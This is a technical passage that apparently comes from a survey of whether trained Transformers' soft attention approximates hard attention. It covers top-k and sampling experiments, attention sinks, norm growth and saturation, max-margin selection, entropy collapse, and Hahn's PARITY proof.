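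The number of positions attended to grew with the input, but more slowly than the input's length, so an engineer could fairly say that attention became sparser. In a theorem about inputs of unlimited length, however, "a few positions" has to mean a number that stays fixed as the input grows. Top-k attention with a $k$ in the hundreds or thousands could approximate such a model at one length, but longer texts would need a larger $k$.

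## Whether a head's output depends only on its most attended positions

Hahn infers from concentrated attention that trained heads often behave like hard attention. This inference assumes that positions with small weights have little effect on a head's output. That may be false if some of those positions have long value vectors, or if thousands of them have value vectors that point in similar directions, so their effects add up.

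### From weights to outputs

One way to measure the effect of the less attended positions is to drop them and see how far the output moves. Tzachristas, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *A Mathematical Theory of Top-k Sparse Attention via Total Variation Distance*, derive the exact error for top-k attention. Let $\delta$ be the total weight of the dropped positions. Let $\bar v_{\text{top}}$ and $\bar v_{\text{rest}}$ be the average values of the kept and the dropped positions, weighted by attention. The full output is $(1-\delta)\,\bar v_{\text{top}} + \delta\,\bar v_{\text{rest}}$, while top-k attention outputs $\bar v_{\text{top}}$ alone. The difference between them has length

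$$\text{error} = \delta \,\lVert \bar v_{\text{rest}} - \bar v_{\text{top}} \rVert$$

In the running example, with scores (3, 7, 4, 7) and values (5, 1, 5, 3), top-2 attention drops the first and third positions. Their total weight is 0.033 and their values average 5, while the values at the kept positions average 2. The error is 0.033 × (5 − 2), or about 0.10, which is the difference between the soft output of 2.10 and the top-2 output of 2.

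Under the same formula, dropping positions can have very different effects on heads with equally concentrated attention. If the dropped positions have the same average value as the kept ones, dropping them changes nothing, even if they had half the weight. But suppose a head gives 90% of its weight to a position whose value vector is zero. Its output then comes entirely from the other 10%, and top-1 attention would output zero. This head could still look close to hard attention by any of the usual measures of concentration.

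*Contribution Weights* (2026) proposes a measure that takes the values into account. For the output $o_i$ at position $i$, the contribution of position $j$ is

$$c_{ij} = \alpha_{ij} \cdot \frac{\lVert \tilde v_j \rVert}{\lVert o_i \rVert} \cdot \cos(o_i, \tilde v_j)$$

Here $\tilde v_j$ is the value vector multiplied by the head's part of the matrix that combines the heads. The first factor is the attention weight, and the second is the length of $\tilde v_j$ relative to the length of the output. The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Contributions sum to 1, as attention weights do, but they can be negative. In the running example, the second and fourth positions both have attention weights of 0.48, but their contributions are 0.23 and 0.69 because their values are 1 and 3.

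The paper tested this measure on four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It ranked the tokens in each layer, removed the highest- or lowest-ranked ones by setting their value vectors to zero, and recorded how much worse the model predicted the text. If a ranking is good, removing the highest-ranked tokens should be very harmful and removing the lowest-ranked ones nearly harmless. The paper compared rankings by attention weight, by weight times value length (with and without a correction for the length of the layer's output) and by contribution. On mathematical word problems, contribution gave the best ranking for all four models at every removal rate, and attention weight alone gave the worst. Adding direction to the measure helped more than adding length.

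Attention weight still partly predicts how much a token contributes to a head's output. In Llama-3.1-8B, it explained 45% of the variance in contribution among tokens after the first, and weight times direction explained 83%. For the first token, attention weight explained only 8%.

### Attention sinks

The first token is a special case because it is the most common attention sink. In Llama-3.1-8B it received 71% of the attention on average but accounted for only 14% of the output.

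Softmax weights sum to 1, so a head must attend to something even when no position is relevant. Clark and colleagues suspected that BERT's heads attend to the separators in this case. *Contribution Weights* summarises several later explanations of sinks in language models. In one, the sink absorbs unneeded attention, and because its value vector is short, the head outputs almost nothing for that query. In another, the sink acts as a bias, a roughly constant vector that the head can add to its output. In a third, sinks slow the mixing of information between positions. These explanations are compatible, since a head that attends mostly to a sink does all three to some degree.

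The paper adds a fourth account, based on the direction of the value vectors. In Llama-3.1-8B, the values of ordinary tokens tend to point in a shared direction, with an average pairwise cosine of about 0.2. The first token's value points slightly the other way, with a cosine of about −0.2 to the rest. The paper's hypothesis is that many small attention weights push the output in the shared direction, whether or not the tokens are relevant, and that the sink cancels this push.

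Positions with small weights have a much larger combined effect when their value vectors partly share a direction. Suppose 1,000 positions each have a weight of 0.0001 and a value vector of length 1. If the vectors are all perpendicular, their weighted sum has a length of 0.003. If the cosine between every pair is 0.2, the length is 0.045, about 14 times as large.

To test whether the sink's value matters, the paper shrank it step by step towards zero in the layers that have sinks, and the model's predictions got steadily worse. This counts against the idea that sinks are just a place to put unused attention. It doesn't show that sinks work by cancellation, because removing a useful bias would also make predictions worse. If the cancellation hypothesis is right, the small attention weights matter enough that training has produced a way to counteract them.

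Sinks also affect how concentrated a model's attention appears. The table gives the average entropy, in nats, of the attention weights and of the contributions in the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The attention figures are the ones mentioned earlier, and the entropy of the contributions is calculated from their absolute values.

| Quantity | With the first token | Without the first token |
|---|---|---|
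| Attention weights | 1.21 | 2.61 |
| Attention weights times value length | 2.30 | 2.58 |
| Contributions | 1.79 | 2.27 |

With the first token included, the contributions are more spread out than the attention weights, so part of the measured concentration is on a token that carries little content. Without the first token, the contributions are somewhat more concentrated than the attention weights, with an entropy of 2.27 (roughly 10 positions) compared with 2.61 (roughly 14). This slightly supports Hahn's argument, but the average is still well above the single position that unique hard attention would use.

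### Keeping only the most attended positions

A more direct test is to change the attention rule in a trained model and see whether the model still works. Researchers have mostly done this to save computing time, and nearly all of them use top-k attention.

An early example, *AxFormer* (Nagarajan, Sen and colleagues, 2020), took BERT-style models trained for particular language tasks and let each token attend only to its 30 highest-scoring positions. It tested this one layer at a time and kept the change only where it reduced the loss on held-out data. The change helped in some layers, but making it in every layer lowered accuracy, particularly because of the deeper layers. Although the paper used the word "hard" for this method, the 30 positions kept their unequal softmax weights, so it was not hard attention in either of the theoretical senses.

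In *Memory-efficient Transformers via Top-k Attention*, Gupta, Dar and colleagues (2021) trained Transformers with top-k attention from the start. These models performed as well as ordinary ones at language modelling and on a set of tasks with long inputs, so top-k attention is enough to learn these tasks. But the models may have adapted to the restriction during training, so heads trained with ordinary softmax could still depend on positions outside the top k.

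More recent work applies top-k attention to trained models without retraining them. In *Kascade*, Deshmukh, Goyal and colleagues (2025) began by measuring how much of the attention weight in Llama-3.1-8B fell on the top 256 positions, using question-answering texts that averaged about 2,300 tokens. In almost all heads outside the first layer, these positions held at least 95% of the weight, though they made up only about 11% of the average text.

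They then computed all the scores and kept only the positions with the most weight. Researchers call this "oracle" top-k because it selects positions using all the scores, so it saves no time itself. With the first layer left unchanged, the model answered questions as well as it did with full attention when it kept 2.5% of the positions (according to the paper's text) or 5% (according to the plot's caption).

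Deshmukh and colleagues left the first layer unchanged because its attention is much flatter. They measure a layer's importance by how much its attention changes the token vectors, and by this measure the first layer is the most important. This is some evidence against Hahn's claim that the most important heads focus on a few positions, although the measure applies to whole layers, not individual heads.

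Joshi, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Context Sparsity*, ran oracle top-k on 20 models from five families. On difficult search and question-answering tasks with 32,000 tokens, they kept one position in 50, or about 650. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 stayed within 3 points of its normal score, while the 1.5-billion-parameter version fell from 60 to 38. In families that use only ordinary attention, larger models' scores generally fell less.

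They also tested a 27-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-27B, on repairing real software. Keeping about 4% of the positions, including the first 128 and the last 128, changed each layer's attention output by about 9%. On the 58 tasks that ran properly under every setting, the model solved 75.9%, compared with 77.6% with full attention. On a larger set of 70 tasks, which included runs that reached the step limit, it solved 67.1% instead of 71.4%. A model can thus keep most of its performance when its attention outputs change noticeably, so good results on a task don't show that the dropped positions had no effect.

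Joshi and colleagues restricted attention only while the model was generating its answer. The model had already processed the whole prompt with full attention, so the vectors at the positions it kept could contain information from the positions it later dropped.

Zhu, Hu and Kozlowski (2026), in *Approximating Softmax in Pretrained LLMs*, imposed a stricter condition by changing the attention rule for every token in every layer. They then measured how well the models predicted encyclopedia text in blocks of 2,048 tokens. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

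| Share of positions kept | Increase in perplexity (%) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.13 |
| 25% | 0.83 |
| 1% | 90.5 |

Dropping the less attended half of the positions hardly affected the model, but keeping only the most attended 1% ruined it. A token in these blocks can attend to about 1,000 earlier positions on average, so 1% is around ten positions. So this model needed more than "a few" positions in Hahn's sense, at least when the limit applied everywhere at once. The model is small, and Joshi and colleagues' results suggest that larger ones would lose less.

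### What the other positions add together

Top-k attention removes thousands of small weights at once. If this harms a model, a few of the dropped positions may have mattered individually, or they may have mattered only as a group. A method that uses just as few positions but picks some of them at random can distinguish between these explanations.

*Certified Sparse Attention via Perturbed Retrieval* (Li, 2026) describes such a method. It expresses each position's weight as a fraction $w$ of the largest weight and sets a threshold $t$. It always reads positions with $w$ above $t$. It reads each of the others with probability $w/t$ and counts those it reads as if their weight were $t$. For example, 1,000 positions with $w = 0.001$ have a combined weight of 1. With a threshold of 0.1, the method reads about 10 of them and counts each as 0.1, so the total is still about 1. The method lowers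 the threshold until it can guarantee, with high probability, that the error is small.

Li compared this method with oracle top-k on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Both methods read the same number of positions per head at each step, around 450 for Llama-3.1-8B on texts of 32,000 tokens. Top-k also matched full attention on the ten main tasks, but it failed on a task that requires finding the most common words in a text.

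| Model | Full attention | Oracle top-k | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.8 | 12.0 | 25.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 86.0 | 44.4 | 86.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.8 | 34.4 | 74.4 |

Top-k roughly halved the scores, while sampling nearly preserved them. Sampling also skips most of the low-weight positions, so no single one of those positions can have been essential. The models needed a fair estimate of their combined effect. Finding the most common words involves counting across the whole text, and the Transformer Programs limited to unique hard attention also did worst at counting.

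Oracle top-k also did worse outside counting tasks. When the models predicted the text of books, it raised perplexity by 4.8% to 11.5%, while sampling changed perplexity by less than 0.1%. Most of the ten main tasks ask for information from particular places in a text, which may be why they didn't show the difference.

Joshi and colleagues found a similar pattern. On their tasks with 32,000 tokens, top-k reduced Qwen2.5-1.5B to about 63% of its normal score, but a method that adds randomly chosen positions to the top ones brought it close to 100%. They conclude that attention can be extremely sparse if the selection method is good enough. That is reasonable as a claim about how much computation attention needs, but the result is evidence against the hard-attention model, because the random positions help only if the part of the distribution that hard attention discards affects the output.

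### Replacing the soft weights

Top-k experiments test whether attention is sparse, meaning that a limited set of positions is enough. Hardness is a stronger property, because neither kind of hard attention allows unequal weights among the positions a head attends to. In every top-k experiment above, the kept positions retained their unequal softmax weights, so the experiments did not test whether attention is hard.

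Zhu and colleagues tested whether those unequal weights matter. In one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B at a time, they kept only the positions with above-average scores and compared softmax weights with equal weights on those positions. Equal weights made the predictions worse in all 28 layers, so the relative weights of the kept positions matter as well as which positions are kept. The experiment doesn't test average-hard attention, because about half of all positions have above-average scores, while average-hard attention would average only over positions exactly tied for the highest score.

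The models can work with rough softmax weights, as long as these still distinguish strong matches from weak ones. In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues rounded each weight, relative to the largest, to a power of two. In the running example, the two lower positions have 0.050 and 0.018 times the largest weight, which would become 1/16 and 1/64. Across ten models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the rounding raised perplexity by less than 1% in nine and by 1.5% in the tenth.

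Sharpening the attention weights tests hardness a little more directly. Zhu and colleagues multiplied all the scores by a constant above 1, which sharpens the weights as a lower temperature would, or by a constant below 1, which flattens them. They chose the constants so that both changes altered the weights by the same average amount. Flattening did more harm than sharpening in seven of the ten models and less in two, with no clear difference in the last. So for most of these models, a step towards hard attention does less harm than an equal step towards uniform attention. But the steps were small, so the models could still fail long before the temperature reached zero.

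None of these studies replaces softmax with unique hard or average-hard attention throughout a current large language model. The closest evidence comes from much smaller models. For example, the addition program lost most of its accuracy when Lee and colleagues made its choices discrete, but that change affected more than attention.

Attention sinks suggest that directly replacing soft attention with hard attention would work poorly. If the first token receives 71% of the attention on average, it must be the highest-scoring position for many queries. For those queries, unique hard attention would output only the sink's short value vector and lose the information the head gathers from other tokens. Average-hard attention would do nearly the same, because exact ties between real-valued scores are rare.

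A measurement by Li also shows how far typical outputs are from the value at a single position. For Llama-3.1-8B on texts of 16,000 tokens, Li divided the typical length of the values that a head attends to by the length of its output:

$$\kappa = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_j \alpha_j \lVert v_j \rVert^2}}{\big\lVert \sum_j \alpha_j v_j \big\rVert}$$

If one position has all the weight, this ratio is 1. The median was 3.6, and a tenth of the ratios were above 8.7. A head would have a ratio of 3.6 if it attended equally to 13 positions with perpendicular values of equal length. It would also have that ratio if it gave 92% of its weight to a sink with a value of zero and 8% to one other position. In the second case, the output would point in the same direction as the value at that other position, so the head would resemble hard attention if the sink were ignored.

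A fairer test of hardness might therefore keep the sinks and allow one further position. Joshi and colleagues ran a similar test on the Qwen3.5 models, keeping the first 64 tokens and between 1 and 128 others. On the 32,000-token tasks, the 27-billion-parameter model came close to its normal score with 4 other tokens, according to the plot's caption, or with 16 to 32, according to the text. The smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, reached only 87% of its normal score with 128.

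These numbers of positions are very small for a text of that length, and they are the strongest support here for the claim that a large model can rely on "a few" positions. But the Qwen3.5 models are hybrids. Many of their layers use linear attention instead of softmax, and those layers can also carry information from the whole text. The retained tokens also kept their soft weights, and the restriction again applied only after the model had read the prompt with full attention.

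## Whether training itself pushes attention towards the hard limit

The experiments on removing positions tested models after training had ended. Hard attention could still be the right idealisation if attention keeps moving closer to it the longer a model trains. Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) argue in *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training* that it does, because training makes a network's parameters larger.

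### Growing parameters and saturation

The norm of a network's parameters is the square root of the sum of their squares. Merrill and colleagues measured it in 104 training checkpoints of T5, a language model with 220 million parameters, and found that it grew in proportion to the square root of the number of training steps. It also grew in every 38-million-parameter language model they trained themselves.

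The next step concerns what a network computes when its parameters are very large. If $f(x;\theta)$ is the output for input $x$ with parameters $\theta$, the saturated network is the limit

$$sf(x;\theta) = \lim_{c \to \infty} f(x; c\,\theta)$$

In an attention head, multiplying the query and key matrices by $c$ makes every query and every key $c$ times as long. The score is a product of the two, so it grows by $c^2$:

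$$\frac{(c\,q_i) \cdot (c\,k_j)}{\sqrt{d_k}} = c^2 s_{ij}$$

This has the same effect as dividing the temperature by $c^2$. In the running example with scores (3, 7, 4, 7), doubling both matrices gives (12, 28, 16, 28) and widens the score gap from 3 to 12. As $c$ grows, the weights approach those of average-hard attention. If the parameters of the earlier layers grow too, the vectors that enter the head can get longer, and in Merrill and colleagues' calculation the scores then grow by a factor of $c^4$.

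Merrill and colleagues prove that a network converges to its saturated version if all its parameters grow without limit and at the same rate, up to a constant factor for each parameter. The proof is short because the condition nearly restates the definition of saturation. The argument therefore depends on whether real training meets the condition.

As evidence, they report that T5's norm followed the square-root trend in every layer, although it grew faster in the later ones, and that the directions of successive checkpoints became more similar. But random steps of constant size would produce both patterns. In a large network, a random step is almost perpendicular to the parameter vector, so by Pythagoras' theorem the squared norm rises by the same amount each time. Each step also gets smaller relative to the vector, which makes successive checkpoints more similar. Even so, the direction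 would never settle, because doubling the number of steps would always turn the vector by about 45 degrees.

T5's steps were nearly perpendicular to its parameters. The cosine between the two rose to about 0.15 early in training and then fell to almost zero. Merrill and colleagues use this to explain the square-root growth. T5 learned something, so its steps weren't random, but these measurements don't show that its parameters settled into the fixed proportions the proof requires.

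### How saturated trained models were

A more direct test is to compare a trained network with its saturated version. Merrill and colleagues approximated the saturated version by multiplying all the parameters by 1,000. They ran both networks on 100 sentences and calculated the cosine similarity between their representations in each layer. A similarity of 1 means that the scaling did not change the direction of the vectors.

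Merrill and colleagues tested the "base" sizes of BERT, RoBERTa, T5 and XLNet, from 2018 and 2019. All four were more similar to their saturated versions than randomly initialised copies were to theirs. For the random copies, the similarity was about zero except in T5. In the last layer of the trained models, it was at least 0.9 for T5 and XLNet and 0.65 for RoBERTa, which had reached 0.94 one layer earlier. BERT's similarity was lower. RoBERTa has almost the same architecture as BERT, and Merrill and colleagues suggest that its longer training explains the difference. The small models they trained themselves reached 1.00.

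These results show that training moved the networks towards saturation, but they don't isolate attention, because the representations also depend on the feed-forward networks and on the vectors carried over from earlier layers. A cosine of 0.9 means the vectors are about 26 degrees apart. A few very large vector entries, which are common in Transformers, can also keep the cosine high while many smaller entries change.

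### Heads that choose and heads that average

Because the small models were already saturated by this measure, Merrill and colleagues could scale up their parameters and count the positions that each head attended to. They did this on 200 sentences, with models trained on newspaper text. The counts peaked near 1 and near 41. The sequences had 83 tokens and each token could attend only to itself and earlier ones, so 41 is roughly the average number of available positions. The heads near the second peak therefore averaged over all the positions available to them.

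Unique hard attention can represent only the heads near 1, while average-hard attention can represent both groups. So if training does lead to saturation, its limit is not the model in Hahn's PARITY proof.

The second peak is also surprising, because scaling up the parameters should stop a head from averaging if its scores differ even slightly. Multiplying the parameters by 1,000 turns a difference of 0.00001 between two scores into a difference of at least 10. The averaging heads must have had almost exactly equal scores, and Merrill and colleagues don't explain how training produced such scores.

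Newer measurements don't consistently show two groups of heads. In one small model in *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), five of eight heads had an entropy of about 0.8 nats (equivalent to attending equally to roughly 2 positions) and the other three about 3.0 (roughly 20 positions). But *Gated Recurrent Transformers* (2026) classified 100 heads in a model that reuses its layers and found only 2 with an entropy below 1 nat and 7 above 4. It put 86 in a "general" category, neither especially sharp nor especially broad. Both studies measured the ordinary soft weights without scaling up the parameters, so the heads could still split into two groups in the saturated limit.

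### Selecting a token by maximum margin

Norm growth alone does not determine which positions a head selects. *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism* (Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues, 2023) addresses that question for a much simpler model, which has one softmax head and sorts inputs into two classes. In the paper's main results, the values are fixed and gradient descent trains only a single query vector $p$. Each token has a fixed usefulness, which is how far its value alone would push the output towards the correct class.

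If one token in each input is more useful than the others, giving it more weight always reduces the loss. Softmax can never give it all the weight, so a longer $p$ is always slightly better, and no finite $p$ is optimal. What can settle is the direction of $p$. The natural candidate is the solution to

$$\min_p \lVert p \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad p \cdot (k_{\text{best}} - k_t) \ge 1 \text{ for every other token } t \text{ in every input}$$

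A support vector machine, a classical method for separating two groups of points by the widest possible margin, solves this problem. Here it finds the direction of $p$ that makes the smallest score gap as large as possible for a given length.

Suppose the most useful token has the key (1, 0), and two other tokens have the keys (0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5). A query of length 1 in the direction (1, 0) gives score gaps of 1 and 0.5. A query of the same length in the direction (1, −1) gives two gaps of 0.71, and this is the maximum-margin direction. If the query grows to length 10 in this direction, each of the other tokens gets about 0.0008 times the weight of the most useful one.

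Tarzanagh and colleagues prove that the best $p$ within a length limit approaches this direction as the limit grows. Their results for gradient descent are weaker. They prove convergence from any starting point only for a single training input whose less useful tokens are all equally useful. With more general data, gradient descent can end up selecting a token that is better only than its closest competitors, and the guarantee requires $p$ to start long enough and close enough to the final direction. When the values are trained together with $p$, they analyse the best solutions of each size, not the path of gradient descent.

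They also trained an image Transformer on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs. The classification token's attention, averaged over 12 heads, narrowed to fewer parts of the image as the norm of the last layer's query and key weights grew. This matches the theory's prediction, but the two trends could share a cause.

Later work relaxed some of the assumptions. *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* (2025) trains the token vectors along with the classification token. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) proves a maximum-margin result for a minimal attention model that must find a matching token and copy what goes with it. With squared-error loss and under some technical assumptions, attention approaches hard selection, but the parameters grow only logarithmically with the number of steps. The stated rate implies that the weight on the wrong tokens falls in inverse proportion to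 the square root of the number of steps, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many steps.

With trainable values, the loss function affects how far attention sharpens. Varre and colleagues proved that all the weight moves to one position under the logistic loss, which always rewards a more confident answer. Under the squared error, the weights generally stop short of that, because the values can adapt until a mixture of them produces exactly the right output, and the gradient is then zero. They found that attention also sharpened only partially when the target was a probability distribution. Language models are arguably closer to this last case, since the best prediction often spreads probability over several plausible next words.

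All of these theories favour the selection of single tokens partly because of the tasks they assume. Tarzanagh and colleagues' joint analysis, for example, assumes that mixing in other tokens always makes the classes harder to separate. This assumption fits finding a word but not counting. The theory also doesn't cover the usual optimisers. *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (2025) proves maximum-margin results for Adam, but only for linear models, and leaves attention to future work.

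Varre and colleagues also provide evidence that some sharpening comes from softmax and not from the task. They compared two 7-billion-parameter language models with matched settings and computing budgets, one using softmax and the other a sigmoid that scores each position separately. The softmax heads gave a clearly larger share of their total weight to the top token. Much of this concentration may be on attention sinks, so it doesn't show that the top token was the most relevant one.

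### What keeps scores from growing

The saturation argument needs growth without limit, but real training stops. How large the scores have to be by then depends on the number of positions. *Learning Less Is More* (2026) proves that a head can give one of $N$ positions a weight of at least $1-\epsilon$ only if its highest and lowest scores differ by at least

$$\ln \frac{(N-1)(1-\epsilon)}{\epsilon}$$

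For a weight of 99% among 1,000 positions, this is 11.5.

Weight decay, which shrinks all the parameters slightly at every step, works against norm growth. When Merrill and colleagues trained small models for one pass through their data, strong decay stopped the growth, but a common setting of 0.01 did not. However, a single pass may be too short to show the norm levelling off. If steps of constant size are perpendicular to the parameters, the norm first grows with the square root of the number of steps, then levels off where growth and shrinkage balance. With a learning rate of 0.001, levelling off takes on the order of 50,000 steps at a decay of 0.01 and 5,000 steps at 0.1.

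Stronger weight decay can also improve the model. In *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.2 billion parameters and got the lowest perplexity, 14.83, with a weight decay of 0.1, compared with 15.20 with 0.01 and 15.63 with none.

Some newer models restrict the scores directly, for example by rescaling every query and key to a standard length before computing the score, so that larger query and key matrices no longer produce larger scores. With vectors of 64 numbers and no further scaling, a score can't exceed 8 and a score gap can't exceed 16. Attention can still be sharp within these bounds, but it can't reach the hard limit. In practice the normalisation usually includes adjustable multipliers, which training could still enlarge. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) used this kind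 of normalisation in a model with 160 million parameters, and the model's largest scores stayed moderate throughout training.

Without normalisation, scores can grow fast enough to cause trouble, especially with Muon, a newer optimiser. To prevent this when training the language model *Motif 3* (2026), its developers checked every head's largest score every 10 steps. If it exceeded 100 in the main phase, or 200 in the long-text phase, they scaled down that head's queries and keys. These caps are high enough to permit almost perfectly hard attention, but they rule out the unlimited growth in the proof.

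Attention scores can also nearly stop growing once the main training is over. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) measured them before and after fine-tuning a language model. The highest score in the model changed by no more than 1%, and the norms of the query and key weights changed by less than 0.05%.

### Entropy collapse

Developers restrict scores because very sharp attention can make training fail. In *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023) tracked attention entropy in models for images, speech, translation and text. Steep drops in entropy coincided with an unstable loss. When they doubled the learning rate of a well-tuned image Transformer, the entropy of all its attention layers fell to nearly zero and training diverged.

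To test whether sharp attention causes the instability, they cut the temperature to a tenth partway through training. When they did this at epoch 10, while the learning rate was still rising, attention entropy fell almost to zero and training became unstable. When they did it at epoch 50, the model recovered but ended up less accurate than one trained without the cut. Its attention entropy rose again during the recovery, so training in this case moved attention away from the hard limit.

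Training can become unstable even when the softmax gradient vanishes, because only the gradient for the scores vanishes. The values still receive a gradient, and if all queries attend to the same token, their error signals add up at that token. With 1,024 positions, this can make the signal passing back through the attention weights up to 32 times as large as under uniform attention. *Variance Sensitivity Induces Attention Entropy Collapse and Instability in Transformers* (Hong and Lee, 2025) likewise attributes exploding gradients to the larger norm of the attention weight matrix.

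Zhai and colleagues' remedy divides each weight matrix by the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, then multiplies it by a single learned number. This slows the growth of the scores without restricting what the network can represent. On an image classification task, training with the standard method diverged for seven of eight combinations of settings. With the remedy, all eight trained successfully, with an average accuracy of 81.4%, close to the 81.8% of a carefully tuned standard model. So good performance didn't require attention to approach the hard limit.

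Sharpening can also harm training if it happens too early. *Learning Less Is More* finds that language models learn less well if attention in their upper layers specialises before the lower layers have learned useful representations. Training the upper layers' queries and keys more slowly delays this specialisation.

### Attention over the course of training

Recent studies that follow attention through training find that its entropy drops early, but they find no steady progress towards hard attention. *Sparse Growing Transformer* (2026) found that average entropy in a 16-layer language model decreased early on, except in one layer whose heads all kept about the same entropy throughout.

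Attention often sharpens when a model learns something specific. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) trained a one-layer Transformer on a task with several separate parts. When the loss on one part suddenly fell to zero, the entropy of two of the eight heads also fell. In small language models, *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) found that entropy often fell or levelled off after a model began to apply a grammatical rule to new sentences. Overall parameter growth would not by itself explain why certain heads sharpen at those moments.

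A head can also become less sharp later in training. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) followed one head in each of three language models and measured its attention to the second mention of an item in the text. The table also shows each head's effect, measured as the size of its output along one direction.

| Model size | Attention at the model's worst point | Attention at step 3,000 | Attention at the end | Effect at step 3,000 | Effect at the end |
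|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 0.009 | 0.849 | 0.934 | −1.338 | −6.220 |
| 410 million | 0.062 | 0.722 | 0.336 | −0.246 | −2.105 |
| 1 billion | 0.014 | not measured | 0.527 | not measured | −7.269 |

In the 410-million-parameter model, the head's attention to its target fell by more than half after step 3,000, while its effect grew more than eightfold. Larger values or changes elsewhere in the network can evidently make a head more influential without making its attention harder. These heads were chosen for what they did at the end of training, so they aren't a random sample.

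Further training for reasoning can push attention towards or away from the hard limit. In *S³*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared language models that reason at length with versions that answer directly. They split the difference between the two sets of weights into a part along directions that the direct model's weights already used and a part outside those directions. Adding only the outside part to the direct model made its attention more concentrated, while adding only the part along existing directions made it more diffuse.

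### Training on longer sequences

The length of the training texts also affects how sparse attention becomes. Muhtar and colleagues trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on sequences of 256 to 8,192 tokens and measured them on the same held-out texts. Models trained on longer sequences had lower attention entropy and a larger share of attention weights close to zero, at cutoffs of 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.000001. Both results held at every test length from 512 to 8,192 tokens, so the smaller average weight in a longer text can't fully explain them.

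Each model had the same computing budget, so those with longer sequences took proportionally fewer steps. The model trained on sequences of 8,192 tokens took a thirty-second as many steps as the one trained on sequences of 256, yet its attention was sparser. The opposite result would be more likely if parameter growth over many steps were the main cause of sparse attention. Muhtar and colleagues instead point to position encodings that favour certain distances and to the competition between positions in the softmax.

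Sparser attention didn't always mean a better model. Perplexity improved from 18.51 to 14.51 as the training length rose from 256 to 2,048 tokens, was nearly unchanged at 14.52 for 4,096, and worsened to 16.30 for 8,192. The 8,192-token model was trained for only a small number of steps, which may explain part of that decline.

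## What has been proved about hard-attention Transformers

Many trained heads have concentrated attention, but attention is rarely strictly hard. How much this matters depends on what has been proved about hard attention and whether the proofs hold only when attention is exactly hard.

Most of these theorems concern formal languages, which are sets of strings. PARITY and MAJORITY, as languages, are the sets of strings for which the answer is yes. A Transformer recognises a language if, for strings of any length, it accepts those in the language and rejects all others.

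### Why hard attention is easier to analyse

Under unique hard attention, a head copies the vector from one position. So in a Transformer with one head per layer, each vector the first layer outputs depends on only two input symbols, the one at its own position and the one at the position the head copied from.

This keeps the number of possible vectors small. For strings of 1,000 bits, there are at most 2,000 input vectors, since each combines one of two symbols with one of 1,000 positions. A first-layer vector combines two of these, so there are at most 4 million first-layer vectors, and at most 16 trillion in the second layer. Specifying one of 16 trillion vectors takes only 44 bits, so no single vector can hold most of the information in the 1,000-bit string. Under soft attention, every vector can depend on all 1,000 bits, through sums of exponentials that are awkward to handle in proofs.

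Hard attention makes a Transformer's computation discrete, so theorists can use tools from logic and automata theory, as *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) explains. For example, *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (Lin and Barcelo, 2025) describes an algorithm that converts certain Transformers with unique hard attention into finite-state machines and then decides whether two of them recognise the same language. For average-hard attention without position encodings, no algorithm can decide even whether a given Transformer accepts at least one string.

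### Hahn's theorem

Hahn proves that fixing a small share of the input can make the output of a Transformer with unique hard attention depend on only a small fraction of the rest. A restriction fixes some input positions at 0 or 1 and leaves the others free. For any such Transformer and any share $C$ below 1, there is a constant $c$ such that, for every sufficiently large input length $n$, some restriction leaves at least $Cn$ positions free and makes the output depend on at most $c$ of them.

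The proof removes one layer at a time. For a first-layer head at a position whose symbol is known, we can rank all positions by the highest score any symbol could give them. Suppose position 7 would score 9 if it held a 0, and no other position could score more than 6. If we fix position 7 at 0, the head will read that position whatever the rest of the string contains. Fixing a position slightly lower in the ranking at its highest-scoring symbol also works, because the head can then read only that position or the few above it.

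A layer has at least one head at every position, so fixing a separate symbol for each head could use up the whole input. Hahn avoids this in two steps:

1. Some positions rank near the top for many heads at once. Fixing one of them captures all those heads, so a small number of fixed symbols is enough.
2. Each remaining position now matters to only a limited number of uncaptured heads. Hahn fixes a small share of these positions at random. A head escapes only if the random choice misses all $k$ of its top candidates, and the chance of this shrinks exponentially as $k$ grows.

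A long input has so many heads that some would probably still not be captured. But each head shares candidates with only a few others, so the Lovász local lemma, a theorem from probability theory, guarantees that at least one choice captures every head. The same $k$ works for all long inputs.

Each first-layer vector now depends on a limited number of free symbols, so the proof can treat it as part of the input encoding and move on to the second layer. With two layers, fixing about 10% of the free positions for each layer leaves about 81% of the input free. After the last layer, the output depends on a bounded number of symbols.

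That number can be very large. If each vector depends on $c$ symbols before a step, it can depend on up to $c\,(2^c k H + 1)$ after it, where $H$ is the number of heads at each position. With one head and $k = 10$, the first step raises the bound from 1 to 21, and the second step's bound includes a factor of $2^{21}$, about two million. Hahn stresses that the result is asymptotic. No single Transformer works at all lengths, but for any maximum length, some Transformer gets every string up to that length right.

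The theorem holds even if the feed-forward parts can compute any function and the vectors have unlimited precision, so the limitation comes entirely from attention.

### Why PARITY fails and strings of 1s do not

The Transformer therefore fails on PARITY. At some input length, the restriction leaves more than $c$ positions free, so at least one free position has no effect on the output. Flipping the bit at that position changes the string's parity but not the output, so the Transformer is wrong on one of the two strings. All strings that fit the restriction can be paired this way, so the Transformer is wrong on exactly half of them.

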